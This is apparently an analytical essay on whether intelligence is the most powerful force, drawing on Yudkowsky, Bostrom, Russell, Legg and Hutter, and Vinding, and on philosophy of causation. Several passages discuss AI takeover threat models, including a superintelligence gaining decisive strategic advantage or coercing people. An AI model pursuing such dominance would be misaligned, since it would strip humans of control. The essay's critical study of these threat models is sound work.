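# Is Intelligence the Most Powerful Force? The Claim, Its Rivals and What Follows for Superintelligence

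## The claim and where it comes from

The claim that intelligence is the most powerful force in the world is first a claim about the human past. Humans are slower than horses and weaker than gorillas, yet they largely decide which other large animals survive, and many writers attribute this to the human mind. Writers on artificial intelligence build on this idea, arguing that if intelligence gave humans control of the Earth, machines with much more of it might take that control away.

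A *superintelligence* is a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. An *intelligence explosion* is a process in which machines design more intelligent machines, which design better ones in turn, until their ability is far above the human level.

### Yudkowsky's essay of 2007

The best-known statement of the claim is *The Power of Intelligence*, a short 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. He was arguing against readers who, as he saw it, heard the word "intelligence" and pictured a chess grandmaster who can't get a date. He instead describes the brain as a physical object, about three pounds of wet grey tissue, and calls it "some of the most powerful stuff in the known universe".

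He then describes natural history as an arms race that nobody was winning. Predators had teeth and claws, their prey evolved shells, horns, venom and camouflage, and for every defence some other species evolved an answer. The "Squishy Things", the ancestors of modern humans, had no such equipment. Yudkowsky asks what an observer who knew only about bodies would have predicted for them. The observer would rule out steel tools, because the creature cannot excrete steel and its body is nowhere near hot enough to melt metal. Altering DNA would seem absurd, because fingers are far too big. Flight across continents might come in ten million years, since bodies change at about that pace. These forecasts all follow from the observer's premise, and history refuted them all. Yudkowsky argues that people make the same mistake when they think an AI with an Internet connection could do nothing interesting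 until somebody built it a robot body.

The rest of the essay is about breadth. Yudkowsky argues that "one trick" produced fire, wheat, airplanes and the end of smallpox, although they look like separate achievements that would need separate talents. He describes the trick as the power to "search paths through the great web of causality" and find a way to something that seemed impossible. He also counts guns and money, which critics often cite as rivals to intelligence, among its products. He thinks people hesitate to credit a single process with so much because they do not understand how it works, and he answers that their ignorance is not evidence about the process. Yudkowsky closes by calling intelligence "as real as electricity", only far more powerful, far more dangerous and a little harder to build a generator for.

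The passage about bodies is the strong part of the essay, because it shows that a creature's anatomy is a poor guide to what it can achieve. It does less to show that the cause was the brain, the lump of tissue with which Yudkowsky begins. Humans went from stone tools to the Moon as a species, over thousands of generations, not through the work of any single brain. The essay moves from the organ to the species without comment, and much of the later disagreement is about that step.

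### From Good to Yudkowsky and Soares

The worry about machines is older than the essay. In a 1951 lecture quoted in Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), Alan Turing said he expected thinking machines to "outstrip our feeble powers" before long and eventually take control. He pointed to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose characters had debated the danger and destroyed their machines.

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team, supplied a mechanism in 1965. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good thought that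 an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that humans need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Russell remarks that people who repeat this famous paragraph usually leave out the condition. Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, which Russell reads as a response to the nuclear brinkmanship of the Cold War.

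Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, as Russell's own comparison with a chemical explosion helps to show. A chemical explosion needs each molecular reaction to release enough energy to start more than one further reaction. If each unit of improvement in a machine similarly makes *k* further units possible, the total improvement is 1 + *k* + *k*² + …, which grows without limit if *k* is 1 or more. If *k* is smaller, the sum converges to 1/(1 − *k*), so when *k* is one half, the total is only twice the first gain. Good's definition does not fix the value of *k*. Russell grants that the process might die out in this way and that there is no obvious proof that it would not, though he would not stake the future of humanity on its dying out. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, also makes "returns on cognitive reinvestment" the key issue.

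Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, carried the claim furthest. "Intelligence is, in fact, a powerful force," he said in *The Intelligent Universe*, and he expected its power to grow exponentially until it could change the destiny of the cosmos. He does not call it the most powerful force here, but his view that intelligence "will trump cosmology" clearly implies that ranking. His example is asteroids. Large ones have struck the Earth at intervals of tens of millions of years and altered the course of evolution, but a civilization with adequate technology will see the next one coming and destroy it. Intelligence overrules physical forces in this case by arranging matter so that physical laws produce the outcome somebody wants. Kurzweil then extrapolates far beyond what evidence about asteroids could support. In an interview, *The technology of universal intelligence* (2003),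 he described a civilization that saturates matter and energy with intelligence and then decides whether the universe flies apart. He makes a small concession in the epilogue to his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he credits technology both to brains that build models of the world and to "our modest-looking thumbs".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its most familiar form in *Superintelligence*. Other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws, Bostrom (2014) writes, "but we have cleverer brains". He argues that just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, the fate of humans would depend on what a machine superintelligence did.

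Bostrom puts a step between those two sentences that Yudkowsky covers only briefly in his essay. He says the human advantage in general intelligence was "modest", and that it led to language, technology and complex social organization, which compounded as each generation built on the last. According to his first chapter, production in early prehistory took on the order of a million years to grow enough to support another million people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC, after farming had spread, the same growth took two centuries, and in the present world economy it takes about ninety minutes. Bostrom attributes the acceleration partly to larger and denser populations, which had more ideas and spread them more easily. In his account, then, the process began with a small difference between brains but depended on much else to continue.

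Bostrom notes one respect in which humans are better placed than the gorillas were: "we get to build the stuff". The ancestors of gorillas had no say in what humans would be like. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, makes the same point when he jokes that those ancestors created the human lineage by accident. Russell gave the comparison its name, the "gorilla problem", by which he means the question of whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world that includes substantially more intelligent machines. He accepts the historical premise outright, calling everything civilization has to offer "the product of our intelligence", and treats the conclusion as a problem that a different way of designing AI might solve. Perhaps without meaning to, Russell also offers a counterexample, in which influence comes from position and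 hardly at all from intelligence. The algorithms that choose what people see on social media are, he says, not particularly intelligent, yet they can affect the entire world because they reach billions of people.

The most recent and most severe version comes from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". The first chapter, "Humanity's Special Power", retells the 2007 essay as a parable about gods who compete through the species they sponsor. The hominid-god announces that the game is nearly won. The scorpion-god objects that hominids have "no armor, no claws, no poison", and the redwood-god cannot see how an animal would think its way into orbit when its metabolism makes no rocket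 fuel.

The parable adds little to the essay, but the book and its online supplement add two things. The first is an argument about how far a machine could surpass humans. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. In the supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that even if imitating one neural spike took a thousand transistor operations in a row, a machine could think human-style thoughts 10,000 times faster than a human. They mean this as a bound on what physics allows, not a design. The second is a standard of comparison well above the usual one. They define superintelligence as AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task, but the machine they fear is also "smarter than humanity collectively", which their definition doesn't require.

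To support the step from intelligence to control, the supplement cites the Spanish conquistadors as people who turned relatively small advantages in science, technology and planning into dominance. It adds that the groups in such cases did not differ significantly in brain size or architecture. This is meant to strengthen the case, since a machine's advantage would be larger. But it also means that the conquistadors' advantage was not in individual intelligence, meaning what one mind can do without knowledge, tools and allies from others.

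### Three theses under one name

These writers do not all make the same claim, and a single writer may make several within a page, so it helps to distinguish three theses.

The *historical claim* is that intelligence has shaped history more than any other factor. Most of Yudkowsky's essay argues for this. The *marginal claim* is that intelligence above the human level would bring a large further gain in power. The past is only indirect evidence about this. The *dominance claim* is that a superintelligence would come to control human affairs even from a weak starting position, such as software with no body, money or legal rights. Russell comes close to it when he writes that if a superintelligent machine's goal conflicts with yours, "the machine gets what it wants and you don't". Bostrom's preface moves from the historical claim almost to the dominance claim in three short paragraphs, though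 more carefully than his imitators do. He writes that the machine "could become very powerful" and leaves it to later chapters to argue how it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, his term for a lead big enough for complete world domination.

A person can accept the historical claim and reject the marginal one. An engineer might credit the human mind with every bridge ever built, yet think that a mind ten times better would build only slightly better bridges, and not much sooner, because steel, soil surveys, planning permission and the time concrete takes to harden now set the limits. She rates the past contribution of intelligence as highly as Yudkowsky does, but thinks most of the gain has already been made.

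Kurzweil makes the marginal claim without the dominance claim. Hardly anyone expects more from additional intelligence than he does, but he expects the intelligence that rules the cosmos to be "specifically human intelligence, but not necessarily biological human intelligence". In his account, humans extend themselves into machines, and there is no separate party that could take control from them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, is less optimistic but also does not make the dominance claim. It treats takeover by misaligned AI as one of a range of challenges, and also describes large gains in health and material wealth.

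The third thesis does not depend on the first, either. Someone might think that accumulated culture explains human success almost entirely, and still expect to lose to a machine that thinks 10,000 times faster and can copy itself, because such machines could quickly accumulate a culture of their own. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, an essay from the online community in which Yudkowsky's ideas took shape, takes a roughly similar position. It calls the evolutionary arguments in Yudkowsky and Soares's book badly drawn but says the book's conclusion is probably true. So refuting the story about the Squishy Things would remove only one of the reasons for fearing superintelligence, and defending it successfully would not be enough to show that the fear is justified.

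### Who disputes it

Some critics reject the claim's concept of intelligence. *A Quick Comment on "Intelligence" and Politics* (2007), a blog post from the same year as Yudkowsky's essay, describes intelligence as forming and applying abstractions to serve human ends, which are moral, aesthetic and political as well as practical, and "irreducibly plural". If that is right, describing a machine as simply *more* intelligent is at best incomplete without specifying the ends.

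A larger group accepts the concept of intelligence but disputes mainly the historical claim that it made humans powerful. Researchers on cultural evolution point to knowledge that people inherited and could not have invented alone. Others think energy, geography, institutions, armed force or population size mattered more.

Economists tend to question the other two. Robin Hanson of George Mason University debated Yudkowsky in the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), where "foom" is slang for a sudden intelligence explosion in one place. Hanson expects progress to come from many small improvements spread across a whole economy, which would leave no single machine far enough ahead to dominate the rest. His view still allows for artificial minds to transform the world.

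People also dispute whether such machines will ever arrive. Campanella (2024) cites contributors to Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on AI, who saw "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon" and doubted that one was possible. That is a forecast about engineering, whereas the marginal and dominance claims are about what follows if such a machine exists. Someone who thinks nobody will ever build one can consistently accept both claims.

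## What "intelligence" and "power" mean in the claim

Whether intelligence brings power depends on what a writer means by each word. Psychologists usually use "intelligence" for a trait that differs between people and that tests can estimate. AI researchers more often use it for the ability to achieve goals, which an animal, a machine or a company might also have. The claim is much easier to defend in the AI researchers' sense, partly because it is then a much weaker claim.

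### The general factor in test scores

People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, arithmetic or puzzles with shapes, tend to do well on the others. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman attributed this pattern to a single general factor, *g*. An IQ score is a rough estimate of a person's *g*. *Universal Intelligence*, a 2007 paper by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, reports that IQ scores are stable over time and predict academic performance well.

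An IQ score compares a person with other people. Testers set the average at 100 and, in the United States, the standard deviation at 15, so a person who scores 130 did better than about 98 percent of the reference group. That doesn't mean she is 30 percent more intelligent than average. A machine with an "IQ of 1,000" would be sixty standard deviations above the human average, and no group of people is large enough to define that rank. Legg and Hutter wanted a scale for machines, so they looked for an absolute measure instead.

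The correlations between tests do not show that the mind has one general-purpose part. Robin Hanson points out that most mental tasks use many modules of the mind, so scores would correlate even if the modules varied independently. Tobias Baumann quotes him in *Tool use and intelligence*, a published conversation with Lukas Gloor. If there were ten unrelated modules and each test drew equally on six chosen at random, two tests would share 3.6 modules on average, and the average correlation between tests would be 0.6.

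If *g* is one underlying capacity, improving it in a machine would improve all its abilities at once. If *g* comes from overlap, engineers might build a machine that far exceeds humans in some abilities but lags in others, as Baumann expects.

### Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals

Legg collected 71 definitions of intelligence. In the post *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky complains that the 35 from psychologists are "mere black boxes containing human parts", meaning that they describe what people do without specifying what a machine would need to do the same. Legg and Hutter's own definition avoids this problem: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

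To make this exact, they imagine an agent and an environment taking turns. The environment sends an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. Guessing "one" every time is best if the coins are fair, but an intelligent agent would notice after some rounds that the coins were biased and change its guess. The agent's score over all environments is

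Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E.

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after any history of events.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and in which the total reward cannot exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
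- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, on some chosen "reference machine".
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit in its description. Some such weighting is necessary because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter justify this one by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Ordinary intelligence tests reward the same preference. A candidate asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

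Suppose there are only two environments. In the first, a switching game adapted from one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent presses "up" or "down" each round. The rounds are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the agent earns the reward if it presses a different button from the round before. In the second, the agent plays chess and earns 1 for a win. If the switching game takes 3 bits to describe and chess takes 10 (real figures would be far larger), their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that always alternates and cannot play chess scores 1/8 × 1 + 1/1,024 × 0 = 0.125. A chess champion that always presses "up" scores 1/8 × 0 + 1/1,024 × 1, or about 0.001. The simple agent therefore counts as 128 times as intelligent. Legg and Hutter likewise give a very low score to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, because it can do only one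 thing. A basic learning program that picks up simple patterns everywhere ranks above it.

The result depends heavily on the reference machine. On a machine with the rules of chess built in, chess might take 3 bits and the switching game 10, which would reverse the ranking of the two agents. Mathematicians often treat the choice of machine as harmless because it changes K by at most a constant, but here the constant is in an exponent, so a difference of seven bits changes a weight 128-fold. Legg and Hutter, who devised the measure, expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter concluded in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the measure is "entirely subjective". *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also rejects Occam's razor as a motivation for the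 formula.

The weighting causes a more specific problem for the question of power. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments describable in 100 bits or fewer determine almost the entire score, though almost all environments take more. A hundred bits is about twelve letters of ordinary computer text. An environment with rival governments is unlikely to have a description that short, so the measure gives almost no weight to situations in which anyone gains or loses power. Legg and Hutter suspect that humans might not score especially high compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialized for human senses. If they are right, the species that dominates the Earth may not score highest on the best-known formal measure of intelligence.

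Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimization is the ability to steer the future towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference, as Deep Blue steered the board towards a win against Kasparov's efforts. "Cross-domain" separates people from bees and beavers. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. "Efficient" separates engineering from natural selection, which also optimizes across many domains but takes far more time and computation. Legg and Hutter leave efficiency out of their definition, arguing that nobody would call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

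### Vinding's denial that there is one thing

In *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding denies that "intelligence" refers to any single faculty. He thinks it is "tools all the way down", since RNA is a tool that built DNA, and DNA built the structures of the brain, which are also tools. He suggests that he might count as an "intelligence eliminativist", someone who finds only "a bunch of hacks" where others see a special ingredient. He credits humans' position to a set of tools that includes upright walking, vocal cords, skilled hands and a brain that can absorb culture. He argues that a competent head on a body without arms or legs would not escape from a lion.

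Vinding does not deny that differences in IQ have consequences. He compares a single measure of intelligence to a country's GDP, an informative number that depends on countless things. He also claims that world GDP predicts a randomly chosen person's ability to achieve her goals far better than her IQ does. This is plausible if we compare different periods of history, since a person of average ability can now cross an ocean in a day, which no genius could do in 1700.

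Vinding also suggests that a composite quantity is unlikely to explode, but the comparison with GDP supports this less well. He asks why nobody fears that GDP will suddenly take off at some level, yet he grants in *When Machines Improve Machines* that the world economy's growth rate has risen rapidly in the past. Many parts that reinforce one another can grow as fast as one part. His view still undermines the idea that intelligence is a dial somebody could turn up.

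Calling the brain a tool also rules out the familiar question of whether tools or intelligence did more for humanity, because the brain then counts on the side of the tools. Yudkowsky does the opposite when he counts guns and money as products of intelligence. Both writers classify the evidence so that their own side is sure to get the credit.

### Power over things and power over people

In *Power: A New Social Analysis* (1938), the philosopher Bertrand Russell defined power as "the production of intended effects". A farmer who drains a marsh has power in this sense, and so does a general who takes a city. The definition excludes unintended effects, however large. Early hunters probably helped wipe out many of the largest land animals, but presumably they only wanted meat.

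The political scientist Robert Dahl considered power only as a relation between people. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), he proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A chemist who invents a better battery has gained power in Bertrand Russell's sense, but not necessarily in Dahl's, because nobody has to obey her.

The political and social theorist Steven Lukes thought that Dahl's test misses the most effective kind of power. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), he argued that A may also shape what B wants, so that B complies willingly and without visible conflict. This kind of power is hard to prove, because an observer needs some idea of what B would have wanted without A's influence.

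The *historical claim*, that intelligence has shaped history more than any other factor, comes closest to Bertrand Russell's sense of power, although "shaped" also includes extinctions and other effects that nobody planned. His sense is also enough for the *marginal claim* about intelligence above the human level. A machine that cured diseases much faster than human researchers would support that claim, even if it never gave anyone an order. The *dominance claim* requires power over people, in Dahl's sense if they resist and in Lukes's if the machine changes their wishes so that they don't.

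The end of smallpox is therefore good evidence that thinking can produce intended effects in nature, but much weaker evidence that it can make people obey. Control over things often leads to control over people, as guns show, but a defender of the dominance claim has to argue for that step. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, base much of their case against the claim on a similar distinction between capability and power.

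### The circularity problem

Bertrand Russell defines power as producing intended effects, which is nearly the same as Yudkowsky's definition of optimization as steering the future towards preferred outcomes. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) also calls Legg and Hutter's concept of intelligence "optimization power". If intelligence already means a kind of power, the claim that intelligence brings power is true by definition. This problem appears in each of the three premises of the argument from human history to machines.

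1. Intelligence gave humans control of the Earth.
2. A superintelligence would have far more intelligence than humans have.
3. Whatever has far more of the thing that gave humans control could take control from them.
4. Therefore a superintelligence could take control from humans.

Suppose first that intelligence means *goal-achieving ability*, meaning how well an agent achieves its goals across many situations with whatever knowledge and tools it has. Then the premise that intelligence gave humans control is nearly true by definition, and it explains human success about as well as "race-winning ability" explains why a runner won. The premise that something far more intelligent could take control is also nearly true by definition, because those situations include conflicts with humans.

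The difficulty moves to the premise that a superintelligence would have far more of this ability. A program might surpass everyone at mathematics, chemistry and strategy while running on one computer that its owner can switch off. It may then be less able to achieve its goals than the owner is. Anyone who says it would be more able must show how it would get money, equipment and allies, which is the kind of thing the argument was meant to establish.

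If intelligence instead means *individual intelligence*, what one mind can do on its own, a superintelligence would have far more of it almost by definition. But whether individual intelligence gave humans control becomes an empirical question, and the answer may be no. The premise that more of it would be enough to take control is also empirical. That premise could be false even if individual intelligence fully explains how humans gained control, because further increases in intelligence might bring smaller gains.

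All three premises seem obvious only if "intelligence" means the ability to achieve goals in the premises about control but individual intelligence in the premise about the machine. That shift in meaning makes the argument invalid.

The claim is only nearly true by definition. Goal-achieving ability is an average over many situations, and history is only one of them, so even the most capable agent can lose. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner points to a series of ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or No?" The player keeps the note whenever she answers "Yes", so by the thirteenth round an intelligent player has learned to say "Yes". In that round the questioner shoots anyone who says it. A player who wasn't intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "No" and live.

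Some definitions fall between the two senses. The computer scientist John McCarthy, whom Legg and Hutter quote, called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". *Defining Intelligence*, a paper that tries to unify the vocabulary of psychology and computer science, proposes the maximal capacity to complete *novel* goals, so stored routines count for less. McCarthy's wording turns the claim into an empirical question that neither definition settles: how much of the difference between those who achieve their goals and those who don't comes from the computational part?

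Yudkowsky thinks little depends on these definitions, because if a machine can build a structure around a star, it hardly matters whether anyone calls it intelligent. He argues that someone who asks why fire is hot should start by pointing at the bright orange stuff coming out of the sticks, since defining fire in terms of phlogiston would already be a theory. He likewise points to "that sort of smartish stuff coming out of brains", which plays chess and invents guns.

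Yudkowsky is right about such a machine, but the argument from history does depend on what "intelligence" means. It uses what happened to humans as evidence about machines, which works only if the same thing was at work in both. Pointing to what brains produce, guns included, also assumes part of the answer, because it repeats the step he took from the single brain to the species in his 2007 essay. He concedes that the quantity in his definition does not correspond very directly to most of what historians can observe.

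### Gloor and Baumann on lions

The conversation between Gloor and Baumann on the Center on Long-Term Risk's blog began with the sentence "Intelligence is the only advantage we have over lions." Baumann objected that the advantage comes from weapons, which took thousands of years of cultural evolution to develop. He said that a single human without technology doesn't rule the Earth any more than a lion does.

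Gloor replied that a lion could not use the weapons even if it had them. He also pointed out that cultural evolution had made people more intelligent "in the 'goal-achieving capacity' sense", through specialization, printing and better nutrition. He then proposed separating two senses of "intelligence", differences in innate cognitive algorithms and the difference these make after a lifetime of learning and practice with tools. In his view, the innate difference matters a great deal in an environment full of useful tools but little in a bare one such as the Stone Age, where a superintelligence would most likely run out of electricity before it achieved anything.

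Baumann suggested keeping "intelligence" for innate cognitive ability and said he would "simply call" the ability to achieve goals "power". Gloor saw tools as part of an environment that amplifies intelligence, but Baumann credited the billions of past and present people who had made each human more powerful by building tools and passing on knowledge. He thought the lion was unlucky that nobody had done the same for it. Gloor asked whether there was then a possible world in which lions with lion-sized tools made human lives miserable. Baumann said yes, or at least for chimpanzees or elephants, and added in a note that he meant only that physics allows it.

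Baumann concluded that the dispute was mostly semantic, and he was largely right about the original sentence. If intelligence means the ability to achieve goals, the sentence is nearly empty, because it amounts to saying that humans beat lions because they are better at getting what they want. If it means innate cognitive ability, the word "only" makes the sentence false, because hands and inherited knowledge are also advantages. Gloor can still defend the weaker claim that a difference in innate cognition was necessary, and that without one no amount of tools would have put lions in charge. Baumann came close to accepting this when he allowed that tools may suit "individuals with superior cognitive ability".

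After the clarification, Baumann and Gloor still had a substantive disagreement about machines that clearer definitions could not settle. Baumann thought it fairly likely that a smarter-than-human general AI could achieve dominance, perhaps by coercing people into doing what it could not do itself. But he doubted that such a system would arrive all at once. He expected machines to pass humans in one domain after another, with social skills and large-scale strategy among the harder ones. Gloor saw a possible threshold beyond which each improvement helps produce the next.

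### Hard cases

Charisma includes mental work, such as judging an audience and choosing the right words, and Yudkowsky's examples of optimization include finding an argument that is more likely to persuade somebody. It also includes advantages such as a handsome face or an attractive voice, which Vinding says have nothing to do with intelligence in any usual sense. If all of charisma counts as intelligence, every popular leader supports the historical claim, but IQ scores are no longer a good guide to intelligence. Excluding charisma entirely means that much political success has some other cause.

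Legg and Hutter define intelligence by how an agent performs, whatever happens inside it, so a corporation qualifies as intelligent. The software engineer Ramez Naam, whom Vinding quotes, calls companies such as Intel superintelligences that already improve themselves, because Intel uses its chips to design faster chips. Yet Intel's growth slowed as it became larger. If such companies are superintelligences, then superintelligences have existed for decades without an intelligence explosion, and both the marginal and the dominance claims look weaker. A defender can answer that Intel's engineers still think at human speed and that no company exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. That is a fair answer, but if companies, armies and states do not count as intelligent, defenders of the historical claim cannot credit these groups' achievements to intelligence without first tracing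 them to particular minds.

Markets are harder to classify because they coordinate millions of people and have no goals of their own. Buyers and sellers have intentions, but usually nobody intends the price of wheat. By Yudkowsky's definition, a market might count as an optimizer if we treat what customers will pay for as its order of preference. Markets would then be a form of intelligence instead of one of its main rivals.

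The same thing happens with natural selection, on a larger scale. Yudkowsky calls it a powerful optimizer across domains, and his definition of intelligence excludes it only because it is inefficient. Legg and Hutter don't require efficiency, though they would still need to say what natural selection's goal is. They also joke that bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth if success were measured by survival or number of offspring. If natural selection counts as intelligent, the historical claim is trivially true, because intelligence made every living thing. Otherwise, a process without intelligence produced the human brain and everything else that evolved, so great effects don't always need an intelligent cause, at least given billions of years.

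In Legg and Hutter's framework, a library would be an agent that never acts and collects only the rewards that come to it anyway. But it can greatly increase its readers' ability to achieve their goals. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, counts books and hard disks among the external memories people have built, "far more reliable than our own". When a doctor looks up a treatment that works, we could credit her intelligence or the book, depending on what we compare her with. Another reader might have misunderstood the book, but without it she might have had no idea what to do.

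The division is even less clear for a language model, a program trained on a vast amount of human writing. Training puts much of the library inside the system, and nobody can remove it to see what individual intelligence remains. With people, we can at least imagine someone who grew up without books. Baumann adds that a language model has easy access to what is on Wikipedia but much less access to skills that nobody has written down.

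## What it takes for one cause to be the most powerful

Even if everyone agreed on what intelligence and power are, the word "most" would still be unclear, because people rank causes in several ways. Courts face this difficulty when they divide responsibility for an injury between two people who contributed to it. In *Causal Comparisons*, the legal scholar Robert Strassfeld considered whether courts could do this by comparing causes, given the "multiple meanings" of the statement that one cause was more important than another.

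Four meanings matter for the claim about intelligence. The most powerful cause might be

1. a necessary cause, without which nothing else happens;
2. the cause that explains most of the differences between outcomes;
3. the cause whose increase would change outcomes most;
4. the cause that produces the other causes.

Defenders of the historical claim usually argue that human achievements would have been impossible without intelligence, or that intelligence produced its supposed rivals, such as guns and money. The marginal claim is about what an increase in intelligence would change. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for another, because a factor can rank high in one sense and low in another.

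### Necessary causes

Necessity is the easiest of these to establish and the least informative. Reaching the Moon required both intelligence and oxygen. Since a cause is either necessary or not, neither ranks above the other by this measure.

A necessary cause can also be weak. The philosopher Robert Northcott (2008), in *Weighted Explanations in History*, measures the strength of a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened if that cause had been different and everything else had stayed the same:

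strength of C = E(C₁ & W) − E(C₀ & W)

- C₁ is the actual level of the cause.
- C₀ is the alternative level, which may be zero.
- W is the background conditions.
- E is the amount of the effect or, for an event that either happens or doesn't, its probability.

A necessary cause that raises the probability of an event from 0 to 0.1 has a strength of 0.1. An unnecessary cause that raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9 has a strength of 0.8. Intelligence could likewise be necessary for steam engines and still leave them very improbable in any given century.

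### Causes that multiply

An outcome often can't be divided among its causes in percentages, such as 70 percent for intelligence and 30 percent for everything else. The Harvard geneticist Richard Lewontin explained why in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974). If two men lay bricks for a wall, we can measure their contributions fairly by counting each man's bricks. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. Lewontin was writing about genes and environments, which he thought combine like mortar and bricks to produce a person's height.

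A rectangle is the simplest case. A plot of 3 metres by 5 metres has an area of 15 square metres, which can't be divided into a part due to the length and a part due to the width. If either side shrank to zero, all 15 square metres would disappear, so by Northcott's formula each side has a strength of 15. The two strengths add up to 30, twice the area of the plot.

The strengths of an effect's causes can add up to more than 1, because they are not shares of a whole. Northcott gives a historical example with invented figures, in which the probability of a Nazi government was 0.8 given mass unemployment, Hitler's charisma and widespread antisemitism. Without the unemployment it would have been 0.1, without the charisma 0.2 and without the antisemitism 0.3. Each cause's strength is the difference its absence would have made, so the strengths are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, which add up to 1.8. Each of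 the three causes was responsible for most of the effect, so proving that intelligence was responsible for most of an achievement does not show that any other cause mattered less.

In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished how much each cause contributed from which cause made more difference. When two people push a stalled car, their forces add up, so both questions have answers. A rectangle's length and width multiply to give its area, so we can't say how much of the area each contributed. We can say which made more difference, but only after choosing another length and width for comparison.

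Sober later wrote about ranking causes with the philosopher Andrew Levine and the sociologist Erik Olin Wright. In *Reading Interrogations #7. Causal Primacy* (2004), a set of replies to his students, Wright says that "more important" has a precise meaning if each cause affects the outcome independently, but he thinks the phrase has no precise meaning if the outcome occurs only when all the causes have certain values at once. Northcott disagrees, because his formula still ranks unemployment above antisemitism in the German example, where the causes interact strongly.

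Wright is correct that a joint product can't be divided into shares among its causes, and Northcott is correct that we can still compare the effects of different changes. But the ranking of causes depends on which changes we compare. If a plot measures 3 metres by 5, adding a metre to the shorter side gains 5 square metres, while adding a metre to the longer side gains only 3. Adding 10 percent to either side gains 1.5 square metres. Comparing intelligence and knowledge is harder still because they have no common unit like the metre.

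### Why the spread of a cause changes its rank

When researchers cannot divide the credit for a single outcome among its causes, they often ask how much of the variation between outcomes is associated with variation in each cause. The standard technique is analysis of variance (ANOVA). Lewontin objected that researchers who do this replace the original question with another, "almost without noticing it", and that the answer depends on the population they study.

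Suppose that a person's output equals intelligence times knowledge, and that the two vary independently. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

log(output) = log(intelligence) + log(knowledge)

The variance of log-output is then the sum of the variances of log-intelligence and log-knowledge. If log-intelligence has a standard deviation of 0.1 and log-knowledge has a standard deviation of 1.0, the variances are 0.01 and 1.00. Intelligence explains 0.01/1.01 of the total, or about 1 percent. If we swap the two standard deviations, intelligence explains about 99 percent. But the mechanism is the same in both populations, because doubling either a person's intelligence or her knowledge doubles her output.

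Real groups could easily differ in which cause explains more. Engineers from the past five centuries would vary enormously in knowledge and probably much less in native ability, so knowledge would explain most of the differences in what they could build. Among pupils who have had the same lessons, intelligence would explain more. Vinding's comparison of world GDP with IQ is also about what explains differences between people, so it doesn't show what a large increase in intelligence would do.

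Lewontin makes an exception for causes whose effects simply add up. In that case, he says, the particular mix of genes and environments in a population becomes irrelevant, and analysis of variance can reveal how the causes work. This exception is too broad if it includes the percentage of variance attributed to each cause. The effects in the example add up once we take logarithms, yet the share for intelligence still went from 1 percent to 99 percent. The effect of a given change in each cause does stay constant.

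Removing one source of variation can even increase the total variation. Suppose half of a population has an intelligence of 1 and half has 2, while nine people in ten have a knowledge of 1 and the rest have 3. The variance of output itself, rather than of its logarithm, is 1.26. If a school then removes all inequality in knowledge by raising everyone's to 3, every output is either 3 or 6, and the variance rises to 2.25. It rises because the more intelligent half now gains more from its extra intelligence, much as Gloor expected of useful tools.

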